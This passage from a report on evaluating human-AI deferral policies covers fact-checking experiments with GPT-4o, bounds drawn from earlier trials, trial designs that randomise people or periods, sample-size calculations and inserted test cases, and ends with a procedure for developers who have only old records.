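(share deferred) × V(s) + (share kept) × (machine accuracy on the kept cases)

This second formula allows for the effect of base rates on people's judgement, because s changes with the policy. It assumes that people know the new share. The experimenters told the participants what it was, but a radiologist might need months to learn how common cancer is in her new queue.

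### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements from a collection of about 42,000 based on Wikipedia, of which 65% were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, assessed the statements without internet access. Participants were right 73.5% of the time and GPT-4o 73.3%, but they did well on different statements.

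| Machine's assessment that the statement is true | Machine alone | People who see the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did worse than the machine when it was confident, although they could have copied its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. In Nikhil Agarwal's earlier experiment, radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight. The best policy lets the machine decide when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and otherwise defers to people and shows them the machine's assessment.

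In their pre-analysis plan, published as *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) committed to testing whether V would hold under new policies. They chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 percentage points between policies. The 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order, in September 2024.

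| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides confident cases, people see its assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Machine decides confident cases, people see only the share of true statements among the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three assessments | 73.2% | 72.5% |
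| People decide everything and see only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The largest error is 1.6 points. The first two policies are deferral policies. Their predicted deferral values were 1.8 and 1.5 points, and the measured values were 1.6 and 1.4. These predictions were easier to get right because the machine decided over half of the statements, and its accuracy was known. Even so, an error of 0.2 points for the whole system is less than half a point on the deferred statements. Showing people the assessment on deferred statements added only 0.2 points, which could have been chance.

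People working without individual assessments were more accurate than predicted, so the measured benefit of showing them the assessment was 3.5 points instead of the predicted 6.2. This is probably because statements on which the machine is confident are also a little easier for people, even when they can't see its assessment. That violates the assumption behind V, though only mildly in this experiment, where the correlations between human and machine assessments were 0.13 to 0.20. The method could do worse in image reading, where the same images tend to be hard for both people and software.

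Participants in both stages worked under the policy in the third row, yet accuracy was 1.2 points lower in the second stage, a statistically significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that small differences between the participants, or the effect of encountering several policies, may explain the difference. The drop is almost as large as the deferral value the experiment was measuring.

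### Treating human accuracy as fixed

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate the error a developer would make by assuming that people's accuracy stays the same. In their example, the machine may only mark statements as true, which it does when x is above 0.58, and it defers the rest without showing its assessment. People who had judged all kinds of statements unaided were right on 61.2% of the ones this policy would defer. V predicts 65.3%, so using the 61.2% figure would understate human accuracy by about four points.

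The difference comes from what people expect. The unaided participants knew that 65% of all statements were true, so they leaned towards answering "true". The deferred group contains a much smaller share of true statements, and people who knew this would lean less towards "true". Nobody ran this policy, so both figures are predictions.

The measured evidence comes from the policy with three possible assessments. The unaided records would have predicted 61% accuracy on statements in the lowest group and 74% in the highest. V predicted 73% and 79%, and participants achieved 73% and 78%. Much of the improvement over unaided accuracy came from seeing the assessment, so the result mainly shows the danger of using unaided records to predict how accurate people will be with advice.

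Both methods predicted 64% for the middle group of statements. The policy that hid individual assessments deferred these same statements, and the results on them matched the prediction. A developer who treated human accuracy as fixed would therefore have made little or no error about the best policy without advice.

### What changes with a better machine or a longer task

Agarwal and colleagues used V to estimate how much people could add to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best mix would still defer 13.9% of them to people but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same sample was 2.3 points. If people made every decision while seeing Sol's assessments, the predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

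This estimate relies on a V measured with a much weaker model. People who know they are working with a better model may follow it more readily or check it less. Errors in the official answers also make such a small difference harder to measure. In 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the official answer, the researchers found 12 in which the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

V also comes from a short task. The median participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, including training, and saw the correct answer after every statement. The study did not test the effects of working a full shift, watching for a rare failure or losing a skill over several years. Participants did get faster during the session. They took 58 seconds per statement in the first block when they saw the exact assessment, compared with an average of 45 seconds over the whole session, although their accuracy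 was about the same.

To account for these effects, a developer would have to measure V separately at different workloads and after different lengths of exposure. A single curve for V can't distinguish a policy that sends someone 20 cases a day from one that sends 200, if the machine's assessments are the same.

### Bounds from an earlier trial

Software changes often, and an organisation may have run a proper trial only on an old version. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how to use data from such a trial to calculate the best and worst results a new version could have. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026; not the FALCON group), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow that range. In the settings they study, a person makes every final decision and the software either gives an answer or defers.

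The calculation goes through the trial's cases and compares the new version's output with the old one's.

- If the outputs match, the trial's results provide a limit on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that people follow a more accurate version more often, which helps when its answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.
- If the new version defers, the analyst uses results from people who decided without an answer from the software, including the trial's control group.
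- If the new version gives an answer that no version in the trial gave for such a case, the result could be anything from the worst possible to the best. Zhang and colleagues narrow this by assuming that a correct answer never does harm.

Suppose a new version is as accurate as the old one and matches its output on 900 of 1,000 scans, including 200 that both defer. On the other 100, the old version deferred and the new one answers. Without more assumptions, doctors could get anywhere from none to all of these 100 right, so the possible range for the whole system's accuracy is 10 percentage points wide. Now suppose the new version's answers are correct on 80 of the 100, and doctors in the trial were right on 56 of those 80 without help. Doctors should do at least as well when shown a correct answer, so they would get between 56 and 100 right, which narrows the range to 4.4 points.

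The method can also work without a trial if old records are used as the control group. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated judges based on the Dane County data, scoring results from 0 to 1. For a model that raised alerts for 28% of defendants, the bounds were 0.62 and 0.76, and the true value was 0.70. For a model that raised alerts for 80%, the bounds were 0.35 and 0.80. Bounds that are 0.14 or more apart would rarely be enough to tell whether a deferral policy with a predicted gain of 0.04 is worthwhile.

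### Testing whether deferral leaves people unchanged

These bounds are narrower under the optional assumption that, when the model defers, people act as if it didn't exist. This means assuming that δ, the drop in human accuracy on deferred cases, is zero. That drop is the main unknown in a true deferral system, so the assumption removes most of the uncertainty without measuring the drop. Without the assumption, and with only old records, 200 deferred cases out of 1,000 could contribute anywhere from 0 to 200 correct decisions.

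The experiments by Bondi and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption, because people decided differently after a deferral message. The simulated judges don't test it, because Zhang and colleagues programmed them to behave exactly as before whenever there was no alert.

A trial of two models can show that the assumption is false. The analyst compares the results of people working with each model on the cases that both models would defer. Random assignment makes these cases alike in the two groups, and neither group sees a model's answer, so a difference beyond chance means that people respond to something about the model other than its answer on the case.

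The control group can be one of the two groups, since a model that always defers is the same as no model. The developer runs the model in the background on the control group's cases and records which ones it would have deferred. The control group's accuracy on those cases minus the other group's accuracy on the same kind of cases is a direct estimate of δ.

Zhang and colleagues make the comparison separately for each true answer, which can reveal changes that an overall comparison would miss. Suppose two groups each read 1,000 deferred scans, 100 of which show cancer. The first group finds 60 cancers and clears 740 healthy women. The second finds 70 cancers and clears 730 healthy women. Both groups are right 800 times, but the second has a lower threshold for recalling a woman.

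Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because two similar models might change people's behaviour equally while a third changes it differently. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trials of several models that differ in accuracy and in the cases they flag. They also warn against choosing a new version by accuracy alone. In their simulation, the most accurate model mainly alerted doctors to patients they were already watching, so a less accurate one saved more lives.

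### Randomising people or periods

Trials often assign cases at random, as in Dane County, so what people learn from one case can change how they handle the next. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They show that randomising cases gives biased results if people come to trust the software too much, stop responding to its alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it.

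Randomising people avoids most of this problem. One group of radiologists works entirely under the deferral policy and another entirely under the old arrangement. If colleagues share a queue or discuss cases, researchers may need to randomise whole hospitals.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate design, in which some people always have the software, some never have it, some start at different times and some stop at different times. Researchers can then separate people's first reaction from their later habits. The table applies the idea to deferral, with invented results for four groups of radiologists who read comparable deferred scans in the sixth month.

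| Experience of the deferral policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Started today | 83% |
| Six months | 76% |
| Six months, then returned to the old arrangement today | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 3 points. Habituation, the difference between six months' exposure and none before today, is a loss of 7 points, so the total effect is a loss of 4. The last group does 3 points worse than the first under the same arrangement, which Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect. This could reflect either lost ability or habits that wear off in a few days, and the trial would have to keep following the last group to find out which.

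In the running example, the policy defers a fifth of cases and the offline estimate of the gain is 4 points. A one-day trial would show a gain of 4.6 points, but after six months the true gain would be 3.2 points.

A mixed design can measure how much one case affects another. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field trial in which patients could use a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The researchers first assigned two-thirds of the doctors to see some of these patients, then gave the chatbot to a random half of those doctors' patients. The other half and the remaining doctors' patients all went without the chatbot, so a difference between these two groups would show that doctors had changed how they treat everyone.

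Raji and Liu point to a related design from economics, in which researchers randomly vary the share of each group that receives a treatment. A hospital could randomly assign some radiologists to receive 10% of scans, some 20% and some 40%. The scans with the highest deferral scores would go to radiologists under all three policies. By comparing accuracy on those scans between the groups, the hospital could learn how the extra work affects cases that radiologists were already reading, which it can't learn from old records.

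A clinic with only a few radiologists can randomise periods instead of people, for example by deciding at random each week whether the policy is on. Effects from the previous week may carry over, so the analyst should leave out the first few days after each switch. That may be long enough for tiredness to pass, but a radiologist's threshold could take longer to adjust, and a short gap will not restore a skill lost over a year. Measuring these slow effects requires a group that never switches.

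The trial must also last long enough for people to learn what the machine's output means. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to confident assessments, so a designer might exaggerate them, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that accuracy would then be 74.7% if people took the figures at face value, but 73.3% once they had learned to correct for the exaggeration. Showing the true figures would give 73.5%, so a trial that ended too soon would favour the worse policy.

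### How many people a trial needs

Randomising people requires a larger sample because some people are more accurate than others. If one group happens to get several weak radiologists, all of their cases lower its average. The number of cases needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of cases per person and c is the correlation between the results of two cases decided by the same person.

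The published standard errors in the fact-checking experiment imply a c of roughly 0.04, though rounding makes this imprecise. If all cases are independent, a trial needs about 6,300 deferred cases in each group to detect a two-point fall in accuracy, or 32 people with 200 cases each. A c of 0.04 multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + 199 × 0.04, or about 9, so each group needs about 56,000 cases and 282 people.

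A longer trial hardly reduces the number of people needed. At 1,000 cases each, the trial would still need about 258 people per group, because extra cases do little to even out differences between people. Measuring each person's accuracy before the trial and analysing the change helps more. Everyone could also work under both arrangements in random order, as the fact-checkers did. Stable differences between people would then cancel out, but carry-over would become a problem again.

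### Inserting cases with known answers

A trial also needs correct answers, which can be rare or slow to arrive. Airports face this problem because real bombs almost never appear in luggage. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* describes the usual solution, threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener detects it.

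These records can reveal a regime effect during ordinary work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which, under high workload, the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods.

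A hospital could do something similar with old scans whose outcomes it knows. It should use scans that the policy would defer, since accuracy on easy scans is a poor predictor of accuracy on deferred ones. Some should be from healthy women, because the hospital also needs to measure false alarms, while airport test images mostly measure missed threats. To estimate δ, the hospital would insert comparable scans under the old and new arrangements, without showing any radiologist the same scan twice.

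The number of test scans needed is manageable for measuring a team's average change in accuracy but large for measuring one person's. With 100 test scans, a radiologist's measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. With 20 radiologists each reading 100 scans under both arrangements, the standard error of the average change is about 1.3 points, if everyone responds alike. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* similarly recommends pooling data, using a large, representative library of images, and accounting for how hard each item is to see.

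Test cases can themselves change how people work. They make targets more common and often come with feedback, which may both help people find real targets. If a hospital used test cases during a trial and then stopped, radiologists might miss more cancers than the trial suggested. The hospital should either keep using them or add so few that targets barely become more common. Users of an AI agent could also receive test requests, such as a proposal to merge two accounts that clearly belong to different customers, as long as the system never carries out the merge.

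### A procedure for someone who has only old records

If a trial isn't possible before the decision to adopt a policy, the developer should check whether the records include the machine's assessments and whether people saw them. If both are true, the records may be enough to estimate V and predict the results of other policies. If people worked unaided, the developer can still find out how much their behaviour could change before the predicted gain disappears.

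1. **Calculate the break-even drop.** On cases that played no part in training or in choosing the threshold, subtract the machine's accuracy on the deferred cases from the person's logged accuracy. As explained earlier, deferral stops paying when human accuracy falls by this amount. In the running example the figure is 80% minus 60%, or 20 points. With only 200 deferred cases, though, the margin of error is about 8 points, so a cautious developer would use 12. If missed cases cost more than false alarms, the calculation should use those costs instead of plain accuracy.

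2. **List what will change.** The developer should compare the old and new arrangements, including how common positive cases are, what advice people see, how many cases they get, how long they wait between them and how much routine practice they lose.

3. **Find measured effects of similar changes.** The table gives some from earlier sections. They come from different tasks and measures, so they indicate plausible sizes and can't simply be added together.

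| Change | Measured effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| People learn that the machine deferred | Accuracy up 3.5 points | Bondi and colleagues |
| People see the machine's prediction on deferred images | Accuracy down 2.4 points | Bondi and colleagues |
| Physicians see a language model's answer | Accuracy up 11.8 points | Chanda and colleagues |
| Readers use AI on cancers that it misses | Cancers found down 32 points | Taib and colleagues |
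| Prevalence rises from 1% to 50%, in a laboratory | Cancers found up 18 points | Evans and colleagues |
| Doctors work without AI after some months of using it | Adenoma detection down 6.0 points | Budzyń and colleagues |
| The same, after the clinic removes the AI | No significant change | Pedersen and colleagues |

4. **Recalculate the gain for a range of changes.** Suppose the evidence suggests anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 8. The gain in the running example then lies between 5.0 and 2.4 points. The developer should also repeat the choice of threshold at both ends, because a less accurate person should receive fewer cases.

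5. **Decide how much more evidence to collect.** In the running example, even a fall of 8 points leaves a worthwhile gain, so the organisation could introduce the policy to randomly chosen staff first and use test cases to check the estimate. If the person's logged advantage were only 3 points, the same range would run from a useful gain to a loss. Several effects in the table are larger than that advantage and they point in both directions, so the records can't show whether deferral would help, and the organisation should run a trial before it adopts the policy.
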